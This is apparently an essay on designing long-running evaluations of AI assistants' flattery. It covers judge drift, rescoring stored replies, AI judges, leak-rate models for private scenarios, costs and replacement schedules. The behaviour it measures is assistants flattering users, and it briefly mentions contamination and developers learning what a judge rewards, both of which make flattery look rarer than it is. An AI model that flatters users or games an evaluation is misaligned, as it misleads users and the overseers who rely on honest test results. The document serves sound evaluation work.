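Comparing test scenarios with real conversations, or April's replies with March's, works only if the judges apply the same standard to both. Any change in that standard, whether because the same people judge differently or because the panel's membership changes, appears in the judge-drift term $J_t$, which new scenarios do not reduce.

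### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The largest study of judge drift, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. Chatbot Arena users can prefer one of two answers, call a tie or reject both as bad. The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

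Harder prompts could have the same effect. The data contain no prompt text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical prompts. But controlling for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts the trend was still 1.30 points a month.

The voters themselves seem to have become stricter. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month (by network address, so only roughly), the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also stricter from the start. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Better models may have raised people's expectations, but the data can't separate this from closer scrutiny or from other influences that grew over the same months.

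Comparing new judges with veterans would therefore miss much of the drift. If veterans' rejection rate rises by 1.90 points a month and newcomers' by 1.25, the gap between them grows by only 0.65 points a month, about a third of the veterans' drift. (The two figures come from different sets of voters, so this is a rough guide.)

Choices between two answers were much steadier than rejections. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (95% interval for the total change: −1.9 to +1.9 points), while rejections rose by about 14 points. A flattery rate resembles the rejection rate because judges compare each reply with a standard in their heads. The flattery team could add a steadier measure by showing judges an old and a new reply to the same scenario and asking which flatters more.

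The mix of people on Arena changes too. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English. By mid-2025 the share was only slightly more than half, according to LMArena (2025), which runs the site. LMArena calls its users "a rotating user base", but they decide for themselves when to arrive and whether to return. Chen and colleagues followed 6% of voters for at least a month, and those voters cast 29% of the votes. In any given month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. That gap combines the effect of experience with any difference between people who return and people who don't.

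### Learning, fatigue and familiarity with AI prose

Practice can make judges more accurate. For *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), people checked whether AI-written text was supported by its source, and a project lead audited samples of their work at successive stages. Their judgments of summaries improved, and they finished tasks faster.

Fatigue has the opposite effect. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in seven batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between them fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs were most common. The evidence is weak because the sample is so small. Runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If flattery falls from 24% to 20% of randomly ordered replies, the average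 run grows from 2.7 to 3.1 without any fatigue. Evaluators should therefore compare runs with those in a random shuffle of the same labels.

Trained scorers who follow a fixed guide can be quite stable. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from Measurement Incorporated, a company that scores tests, summarises a 2019 journal article on school tests. Essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the total effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

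Experience with AI also affects how well people recognise its writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to label 300 articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one. Most people do little better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50–52%, and another study in which training raised it only to about 55%. These studies compare different people, so they don't prove that judges improve over time, and recognising AI prose is a different task from judging flattery. Still, as judges learn an assistant's habits, they might become more or less likely to notice its stock compliments.

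### Judges who use AI themselves

Estimates of how often online workers use AI depend heavily on the platform and the task. In 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used it for a summarising task. Two years later, for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. Pasted text and other signs suggested that under 10% of respondents on Prolific, a rival platform, used AI, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Neither study could confirm who had used AI.

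In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the 712,930 submissions those people had made on Prolific. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and that share did not detectably rise in over three years. The share completed with help from any AI may be higher, since most of the workers also used other AI services. About half of the affected submissions included ratings, choices or other short answers, as judges' verdicts do, but Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended answers.

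For a small panel, how unevenly assistance is spread across workers matters more than its average rate. Just 21 of the 408 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. A panel of 20 people recruited from such a pool would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of these workers, who might then score a twentieth of the replies for months. If that person delegated every verdict to an AI that flags flattery 10 percentage points more often, the panel's overall rate of flagging flattery would rise by half a percentage point.

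### When the roster changes

A new judge who scores lower than the existing one can hide a real improvement. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video, using 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 that came in batches about every two weeks. Reviewer A scored every batch alone until late May, when reviewer B joined and took over about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores for the agent's overall performance were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

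Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had scored each recording and found that performance had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, although the raw scores showed no improvement. Between early May and early August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the change of reviewers lowered the raw average by 0.34, hiding most of the gain.

Subtracting one number per reviewer would not fully solve the problem. B was much stricter than A about delays in the agent's replies, but the two agreed on whether the video had frozen. B also flagged fewer critical failures. The overall gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, a wider range than chance would explain.

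Departures can distort a trend in the same way. If B had left instead of joining, the raw scores would have jumped even though the agent hadn't changed. A panel that tends to lose its strictest members becomes more lenient even if nobody's standard changes. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the early scores of those who left with the early scores of those who stayed, as long as both groups judged randomly assigned replies. They need a model of selective dropout only if people leave for reasons their recorded scores don't reflect.

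Reviewer A's scores alone show a similar improvement, so the adjustment was probably sound. But if both reviewers' standards had shifted together, the result would look exactly like a change in the agent.

### Rescoring old answers

School assessment programmes check for a shared shift in scoring through *trend scoring*, in which current scorers rescore a sample of answers from an earlier round. Because the answers are the same, any systematic difference between the two sets of scores must come from the scoring. In 2020, scorers for NAEP rescored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012. In the 2019 round of TIMSS, the international mathematics and science study, new and old scores for fourth-grade mathematics matched exactly 97% of the time on average. TIMSS also uses the same scoring guides from one round to the next to keep trends comparable (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues,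 2024, *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*).

The agreement rate alone is a poor measure of drift. For questions with two or three score levels, NAEP aims to keep agreement across years within 8 percent of the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. If the two scorers agreed on 92% of answers, 85% agreement across years would be acceptable. But if all the extra disagreements ran in the same direction, the share of passing answers would have shifted by 7 points. Evaluators should also compare the average scores.

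*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the choice of old answers to rescore can make judges appear to drift when their standard hasn't changed. Suppose the flattery panel flags 20% of replies. A second judge, scoring the same replies in the same month, flags 80% of those the first judge flagged and 5% of the rest, which is also 20% overall. The team then stores 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies. A later panel with the same standard would flag 80 + 5 = 85 of the 200, or 42.5%. Because 50% of the stored replies were originally flagged, the later panel would look 7.5 percentage points more lenient.

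A random sample of old replies avoids the problem. If the team needs extra flagged replies, it should compare the new scores with second scores from the original month, separately for replies that were flagged in the first scoring and those that were not. Only this kind of comparison worked in Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, and it requires scoring some replies twice in every wave. NAEP scores 5% of answers twice in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones.

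### A rotating panel with stored replies

Trend scoring and rotation groups can work together. The following design combines the two for a behaviour evaluation:

1. The team recruits a pool of judges at one time, divides it at random into rotation groups, and staggers their starting months.
2. Each month, it assigns every reply at random to one newcomer and one veteran.
3. It mixes in stored replies from an earlier month, with nothing to mark them as old. No judge gets a reply they have scored before.

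Let $Y_{ijt}$ be 1 if judge $j$ flags reply $i$ in month $t$, and 0 otherwise. A simple model is

$$Y_{ijt}=q_i+s_j+g_m+d_t+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that the original panel would flag reply $i$, $s_j$ is judge $j$'s tendency to flag more or less than other judges, and $g_m$ is the effect of having served $m$ months on the panel (zero for newcomers). The shift that all judges share by month $t$ is $d_t$, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is random variation.

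| Comparison | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers and veterans, same replies and month | $q$, $d$, and $s$ on average | Effect of time on the panel |
| Newcomers now and newcomers then, stored replies | $q$, $g$, and $s$ on average | Shared shift |
| Whole panel now and then, stored replies | $q$ | Total judge drift |
| Old and new replies, same judges and month | $s$, $g$, $d$ | Difference between the replies |

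Staggering judges' start dates at random matters for the first two rows. Otherwise, a judge's time on the panel, starting date and current month are confounded, as are an item's age, batch and wave. People who join later may simply be stricter, as on Arena. The last two rows don't depend on how the judges were recruited.

Testing agencies usually write such models in log-odds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which adds a term for each scorer's severity to the Rasch model used for linking tests. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also allows for scorers becoming better at telling answers apart as they warm up and worse as they tire.

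### Splitting a five-point fall

Suppose March's panel has 20 judges, all new, and flags 200 of 800 replies. The team replaces ten judges, and April's panel flags 160 of 800 new replies. April's judges also rescore all of March's replies:

| Replies | Judges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| March | March panel | 25% |
| March | April newcomers | 24% |
| March | April veterans | 22% |
| March | April panel (average) | 23% |
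| April | April panel (average) | 20% |

The measured rate fell by 5 points. March's panel flagged 25% of March's replies, and April's panel flags 23% of the same replies, so judge drift accounts for 2 points. The other 3 points are the difference between March's and April's replies when April's panel judges both. That difference includes any effect of contamination and any chance difference between the scenarios, which the team can investigate by comparing fresh and exposed groups.

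If two scores for the same reply disagree 8% of the time, the standard error of the drift is about 0.9 points. The standard error of the 3-point remainder is also about 0.9 points, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two months' scores on a scenario. With only 200 stored replies, the standard error of the drift would be 1.7 points, too large to distinguish a 2-point drift from no drift.

The table also suggests that one of the two points is a shared shift, because April's newcomers flag one point less than March's newcomers did. April's veterans flag 2 points less than April's newcomers, and as half the panel they account for the other point. But this split is unreliable with so few judges. If individual judges' flagging rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two random groups of ten has a standard error of 2.2 points. The team could reduce that error by adding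 judges, but not by having the same judges score more replies. It could also compare each veteran's scores with their own from March.

The answer also depends slightly on which panel's standard we use. April's panel flagged 8% fewer of March's replies than March's panel did. If the same gap held for April's replies, March's panel would have flagged about 174 of them, or 21.7%. By March's standard, then, 3.3 points of the fall came from the replies and 1.7 from the judges.

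Either way, we have to assume that the judges' standard changed in the same way for old and new replies. Evidence from Arena partly supports this. Chen and colleagues took 18 frozen models and, for each one, estimated monthly drift using only votes that did not involve that model. Subtracting that drift cut the average trend in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although the trend remained significant for four models. Voters also did not become harsher in the next comparison after seeing a strong model, so mixing old replies with better new ones may do little harm.

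The assumption would fail if a new assistant flattered in subtler ways that judges often missed. The team couldn't detect this using only replies from an older assistant, so it should add some recent replies to the stored set each month.

### Are newcomers or veterans right?

We have good reason to trust unexposed test scenarios, but we don't have the same reason to trust new judges, who may not yet understand the task. In the example, the veterans' lower rate could mean that they have become too lenient, or that they have stopped flagging ordinary politeness.

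A check with known answers can settle this. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, testing programmes often mix expert-scored answers into scorers' normal work, and retrain or dismiss people who disagree with the experts too often. Suppose an expert panel has scored 200 replies and found flattery in 40:

| Judges | Flagged among the 40 | Flagged among the other 160 | Overall rate |
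|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 32 | 16 | 24% |
| Veterans | 36 | 8 | 22% |

The veterans catch more of the flattery and raise fewer false alarms, so their lower rate here reflects more accurate judging. If the veterans had flagged 30 of the 40 flattering items and 14 of the others, their overall rate would still be 22%, but they would miss more flattery than the newcomers.

The expert-scored replies should include borderline cases. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers agreed about visible events, such as a frozen video, but disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Flattery is mostly a matter of degree, so judges could drift far and still pass a test of obvious cases. Experts can drift too, so it helps to record why they gave each score and have them blindly rescore some replies later. Retraining also changes a panel's standard, so the team should retrain between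 waves and have the panel rescore stored replies before and after.

### Replacing an AI judge

An AI judge that runs on the evaluators' own machines keeps the same standard, apart from randomness in its answers. But it becomes outdated if new assistants flatter in ways it doesn't detect, or if developers learn what it rates highly.

An AI judge accessed through a company's service may change without notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' scores for a month. The average drift in Mistral's scores for presidential actions rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system. For most of the chatbots, waiting a month changed the scores less than switching to another chatbot would have. Reordering the items in the prompt also shifted every chatbot's scores, so evaluators need to keep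 the judge's prompt fixed.

Replacing the model that labels data can shift a trend in the results. LMArena uses an AI model to sort users' prompts into categories. In 2025 the share labelled "instruction following" dropped sharply, largely because LMArena had replaced Llama 3 with DeepSeek V3, which applied that label more selectively. Someone who saw only the chart might have thought that users were asking for different things.

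Before retiring an AI judge, evaluators should have the old and new judges score the same replies for at least one wave. The replies should come from several assistants, some with high flattery rates and some with low, because the gap between the judges may depend on the rate. A strong correlation between the two sets of scores is not enough to show that the judges are interchangeable, because raters who correlate equally well with a criterion can still differ in severity (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026).

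### Correcting AI scores with a small human sample

An AI judge can score far more replies than people can, but it may be systematically too strict or too lenient. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-scored sample to correct for this error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of applications to AI evaluation.

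Suppose an AI judge scores one reply to each of $N$ = 8,000 scenarios, and people score a random $n$ = 400 of those replies. Let $\bar A_N$ be the share that the AI flags among all 8,000, and let $\bar A_n$ and $\bar H_n$ be the shares that the AI and the people flag among the 400. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar H_n+\lambda\,(\bar A_N-\bar A_n)$$

If the AI flags 26% of all the replies but only 25% of the 400 that humans scored, the human-scored sample probably contains slightly less flattery than average, so we adjust the human rate upwards. The original method sets $\lambda=1$, while a later version, PPI++, chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise.

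In this example, people flag 80 of the 400 replies and the AI flags 100, including 68 of the same ones. The best $\lambda$ is then 0.64:

| Estimate | Flattery rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 26% | 0.5 |
| 400 human scores alone | 20% | 2.0 |
| Combined, $\lambda=1$ | 21% | 1.7 |
| Combined, $\lambda=0.64$ | 20.6% | 1.5 |

The AI's rate is about 5 points too high by the human standard, even though it looks the most precise. The best combination is as precise as about 735 human scores, so the AI judge saves the team from collecting about 335 of them. A judge that agreed more closely with people would save more.

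The 400 replies must be a random sample, because this formula would give a biased result if people scored only the replies that were difficult for the AI judge. Some newer versions of the method allow for selective scoring. The team also needs a new human sample in every wave, because an AI judge that is 5 points too strict on March's assistant may be too lenient on April's. The method corrects the AI judge only to the current human standard, so if the human judges have drifted by 2 points, the corrected rate has too. The human judges therefore still need to rescore stored replies.

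## How should a replacement schedule be chosen?

New scenarios, extra runs and rescoring all cost money, so the team behind the flattery test has to choose how long each scenario stays, how many enter at a time, how many to hold in reserve, which reference models to run, and what to publish when. Choosing the length of stay also sets the group size. If the suite has 800 scenarios and one group enters each month, groups that stay for $m$ months contain $800/m$ scenarios each.

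### A simple leak-rate model

Suppose a fixed share $\lambda$ of the unleaked scenarios in use leaks each month, and each leak affects every assistant tested afterwards. In a group first used $a$ months ago, a share $1-(1-\lambda)^a$ has leaked. The suite contains one group of each age from 0 to $m-1$, so the average leaked share is

$$L=1-\frac{1-(1-\lambda)^m}{m\lambda}$$

With eight groups and a leak rate of 3%, none of the newest group has leaked and 19% of the oldest has, for an average of 9.9% across the suite. If a leaked scenario's flattery rate falls from 20% to zero, the suite's measured flattery rate is 2.0 points too low. The team has to write 1,200 scenarios a year. With 24 groups it writes only 400, but 28% of the suite has leaked and the measured rate is 5.6 points too low.

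| Months each scenario stays | New scenarios a year | Points too low at λ = 1% | At 3% | At 10% | Standard error of the fresh group's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,400 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 800 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 24 | 400 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 12.3 | 6.9 |

Halving the time each item stays in the panel doubles the work of writing new items and cuts the bias by about half or a little more. It also doubles the size of the fresh group.

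As the leaked share climbs to 10% over the first eight months, an unchanged assistant would seem to improve by 2 points. Once the share settles at 10%, it shrinks measured changes by only a tenth.

The model's timing assumption overstates the bias, because a leak can only affect assistants that are still being trained. If tuning always ended three months before the test, the bias with eight groups would be 0.7 points instead of 2.0.

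### Is 3% a month realistic?

The 3% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have published a monthly leak rate for a private AI test. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (Chen, Lee and Li, 2020) uses the same constant-rate model for exam questions, but its simulated rates, from 0 to 10% per use, are also assumed.

The closest evidence gives only cumulative shares. Besides the model that recited 96% of HumanEval, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested three others, which recited 74%, 9% and 7%. If the monthly rate was constant over the five years since HumanEval came out in 2021, these shares correspond to rates between 0.1% and 5%. These figures are a poor guide to a private suite because HumanEval has been public throughout, and a model may have learned from problems that it doesn't recite.

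They also cast doubt on a steady leak. One model recited 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, and the other three recited none. That looks like a whole file entering the training data at once. Chen and colleagues warn that leaks are probably correlated. If each group of 100 scenarios has a 3% chance per month of leaking as a whole, the average bias is still 2.0 points, but the bias is uneven from month to month. In 43% of months nothing in the suite has leaked, and each leaked group lowers the suite's rate by 2.5 points.

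Leaks can be much faster than 3% a month. *The Susceptibility of Performance Items to Exposure* (Smith, 2014) reports that whole question banks for IT certification exams are often online within days of an exam's publication. Leaks can also have no visible effect on scores. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) looked for gains in one small model's scores after the release dates of several benchmarks and found none, though it could not rule out leakage.

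The team could estimate its own leak rate from the gap between exposed and fresh scenarios. At a leak rate of 3% a month, the expected gap is −2.3 points. After a year of pooling, the standard error would be 1.2 points, so an observed gap of −2.3 points would be compatible with any leak rate from zero to nearly 7% a month.

In the worst case, a developer trains each new assistant on everything in its logs. Then $\lambda$ is 100%, seven of the eight groups have leaked, and the suite's rate is 17.5 points too low. Even with two-month stays, the rate would be 10 points too low. With such a developer, an agreement not to retain the scenarios would help more than any replacement schedule.

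### What new scenarios cost

Published costs per item differ by a factor of more than 10,000. At the cheap end, *FinInteract* (2026) reports 31 cents in AI fees for each accepted question about company filings, excluding the cost of human spot checks on 10–20% of the questions. The 144 research tasks in *DRBench Pro* (2026) cost $1,611 in AI fees to build, or about $11 each.

Tasks written by experts cost far more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates, with low to medium confidence, that GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional work tasks, cost about $566,000, or $429 per task if each of 44 occupations has 30 tasks. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) puts the average cost of writing and reviewing a question for the US school assessment at $3,700. Testing each question on pupils adds about ten times that amount, and roughly half the questions fail.

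| Cost basis | Per item | 1,200 a year | 400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinInteract (AI fees only) | $0.31 | $370 | $120 |
| DRBench Pro (AI fees only) | $11 | $13,400 | $4,500 |
| GPQA (experts) | $270 | $324,000 | $108,000 |
| GDPval (experts, estimated) | $429 | $515,000 | $172,000 |
| NAEP (before trials) | $3,700 | $4.4 million | $1.5 million |

Shortening stays from eight months to four requires another 1,200 scenarios a year and, at a 3% leak rate, removes 1.1 points of bias. This is good value for a team that drafts scenarios with AI at $11 each, and such a team should replace them quickly if it can check them. Checking the extra scenarios takes 200 hours a year at ten minutes each. The change is hard to justify at $270 per scenario, so a team that pays experts would do better to keep the eight-month stay and rely on the fresh group to estimate the level.

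Reference models cost little to run if the test consists of short conversations. A frozen model needs to respond to each scenario only once (with several replies), so each month it runs only on the 100 new ones. The judges can rescore its old replies, which also provides a check on judge drift. Two open models should be enough, and at least one should have a flattery rate close to the assistant's. Reference models can be expensive if the test consists of long agent tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a single run of SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars for some models.

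### Different aims need different schedules

To track change, the team should keep the eight groups and also run the previous assistant on the new group, which takes little extra work. Neither assistant can have trained on those 100 scenarios, so contamination can't affect the difference between their scores. The standard error of that difference is 4.0 points if the two assistants' scores correlate at 0.5, and 2.5 points if they correlate at 0.8. Comparing March's new group with April's would give a standard error of 5.7 points. The change on the retained scenarios is more precise but may be contaminated, so the team should publish both results. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting evidence, similarly recommends rerunning a fixed set, adding a new one and reporting the two separately.

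The precision of a reported level depends on the number of fresh scenarios. The average rate on fresh scenarios over a year has a standard error of 1.2 points with 1,200 fresh scenarios and 2.0 points with 400, regardless of the assistant's exposure to the other scenarios. An evaluator who needs only an annual figure could skip the monthly waves and run all the fresh scenarios at once.

For a single test of a newly released model, overlap with earlier waves has no value. The team should take a block of unused scenarios from the reserve, perhaps 400, which gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points if the measured rate is 20%. It should run competing models on the same block within days, while the scenarios are new to every developer. Scale AI has a stricter policy for its private SEAL leaderboards and, according to Truong and colleagues, blocks models that may have seen the prompts through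 earlier calls.

The fresh group matters most when a result decides whether a model is safe to release. Contamination makes an unwanted behaviour look rarer, so using exposed scenarios biases the decision towards approval. Suppose a developer has promised not to release an assistant that flatters in more than 18% of scenarios, and the true rate is 20%. A suite with 24 groups and a 3% leak rate would show about 14.4%, with a 95% interval of 12.1% to 17.0%, and the assistant would pass. A larger suite would narrow the interval without removing the bias. On 400 unused scenarios, the expected result is 20%, with an interval of 16.4% to 24.2%, and the assistant would not pass.

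The team should write down the decision rule before the first run. *AusClinBench* did this for a 90% accuracy threshold, using the whole confidence interval instead of the point estimate. The question is settled if the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, but the rule requires more items if the interval crosses it. For a safety decision, the assistant should stay unapproved until the question is settled.

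Under this rule, a borderline assistant with a true rate of 15% would pass the 18% threshold on 400 scenarios only about three times in ten. Adding scenarios after an unclear result gives the assistant another chance to pass by luck. If the team checks the results up to three times, it can use 98.3% intervals at each check to keep the total error rate at 5% or less.

Rare behaviours need a similar block of unused scenarios. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in less than 1% of scenarios takes about 300 of them with no failures. A model that misbehaves in 0.2% of scenarios would still fail that test 45% of the time.

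These needs determine the size of the reserve. In the first year, the team needs 2,600 scenarios: 800 to start the suite, 1,100 for the next eleven months, 400 for one release decision, and 300 to replace groups that leak early. Each further release decision takes another 400.

### Rules for running the suite

The team can settle most disputes in advance by publishing rules like these:

1. *Assign at random before first use.* Check all the scenarios for faults, sort them by subject, keep versions of one scenario together, and draw the groups by lottery within each subject. Adaptive exams use a related method. van der Linden (2004), in *Constructing rotating item pools for constrained adaptive testing*, splits a master pool into smaller ones with similar content and difficulty, then rotates them. The test set of *NitiBench+* has 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law, and only one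 from any cluster that shares a question.
2. *Run every group in the same few days.* Use the same settings throughout, and record the exact model version, so that an unannounced update can't pass for a difference between old and new scenarios.
3. *Retire each group on schedule.* Retire it early, and whole, if its text turns up online, a developer reports having trained on it, or a model recites one of its scenarios. None of these reasons depends on the flattery scores.
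4. *Set a statistical trigger for replacing other groups.* Before acting on it, check the reference models, because retiring a group whose scenarios are merely mild would push the suite's rate up.
5. *Publish results at once and scenarios late.* Each month, publish the fresh rate, the whole suite's rate, the gap and their standard errors. Release a retired group's scenarios a year later, but keep a random quarter of the groups secret for good.

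Evaluators can use the secret groups to link later suites to earlier ones. They can also estimate the effect of publication by comparing a later assistant's scores on the published and secret groups, since those scores should differ only because of publication and chance.

*Evaluating the Impact of an Intentional Item Release* (Buckendahl, Smith and Gerrow, 2017) describes how the National Dental Examining Board of Canada released about 7,000 questions, without the answers, after candidates tried to reconstruct its written exam in 2009. The release gave all candidates equal access to the questions, and few people could memorise that many. But a developer can easily train a model on 7,000 questions, and withholding the answers would not protect a flattery test, because anyone can work out which replies would pass.

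### Checking many groups and many waves

With seven exposed groups and twelve waves, the team makes 84 comparisons a year. At the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about four false alarms even if nothing has leaked. Dividing 5% by 84 gives a threshold of about 0.06% for each comparison, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% or less.

At that threshold the team would notice if a whole group leaked and its flattery rate fell from 20% to zero. It would usually miss a group in which half the scenarios had leaked. Making a single comparison each month, between all exposed scenarios and the fresh ones, needs a threshold of only 0.4% and is better at finding leaks spread thinly across the suite.

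How strict the threshold should be depends on what the team will do with the result. A public accusation that a developer trained on the test needs the strict threshold. Replacing a group needs less evidence, because a false alarm only wastes 100 scenarios. For replacement, Chen and colleagues propose controlling the expected share of leaked items among those that stay. The evaluator ranks items by their estimated probability of having leaked, then keeps as many as possible while the average probability among the kept items stays below a limit.

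Suppose the eight groups have estimated probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 15 and 50%, and the limit on their average is 5%. The average is 10%, but it falls to 4.3% without the last group, so the team replaces only that one. Replacing every group above 5% would have removed three groups.

Chen and colleagues apply their rule to single questions. In a simulated exam with 1,000 to 3,000 candidates per sitting and unknown leak rates, it typically flagged fewer than seven questions at a time, although up to 73% of those were false alarms. The flattery test has only one assistant per wave, so a single scenario gives almost no information about whether it has leaked. At a 3% leak rate, an exposed scenario has an 11% chance of having leaked on average, and one reply without flattery raises that only to 14%. The team should therefore apply the rule to groups of scenarios.

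Their method also includes at least five never-used questions in every sitting, to measure candidates' ability independently of any leak. *An Experimental Design to Investigate Item Parameter Drift* (2025) relies entirely on unexposed questions, because the usual methods may fail when every exposed question is at risk.

### Three practical objections

Even a small operator can keep a reserve. Anyone who writes 200 scenarios can hold back a random 100 at no extra cost. When a new assistant arrives a year later, the difference between its scores on the two halves has a standard error of 5.7 points. That is precise enough to detect only severe contamination, of about 16 points, but most public benchmarks can't do even that. Several operators could also share one reserve if they test the same models at the same time. Operators could also generate scenarios automatically. The National Academies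 cite a study in which this recovered its set-up cost only above roughly 170 to 250 questions in a narrow subject, and a flattery test that replaces 1,200 a year is well above that range.

Another objection is that models can change between monthly waves. *GardenBench* (2026) ran most of its models every day for two weeks on an unpublished set of questions, and the most expensive ones weekly or every two weeks. The flattery team could add a daily run of 100 scenarios from groups already in use. Exposure matters less for daily comparisons, because an assistant that changes overnight has probably not been trained on the test in that time. At a correlation of 0.8, the team could reliably detect a jump of about 7 points between consecutive days. With 365 checks a year, the 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms, so the team should use a stricter threshold and confirm any alarm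 on an unused group.

Finally, scenarios written in advance go out of date, and outdated details, such as a user asking about last year's phone, may make the test easier to recognise. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search agents, stores each question as a small program that looks up the current answer every day. If the data are missing one day, the test skips that question for the day but keeps it in the pool. Questions that fail repeatedly become candidates for retirement. Flattery scenarios have no answer to look up, but the team can leave blanks for dates, prices and product names and fill them in just before first use.

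Some scenarios will still become outdated. Reviewers who haven't seen any scores should check each group before it enters, and apply the same standard to the groups already in the suite. If they removed outdated scenarios only from the new group, it would no longer be comparable with the old ones. Keeping a reserve that covers only about a year limits the problem, but each new reserve must then be linked to the previous one so that scores can be compared.
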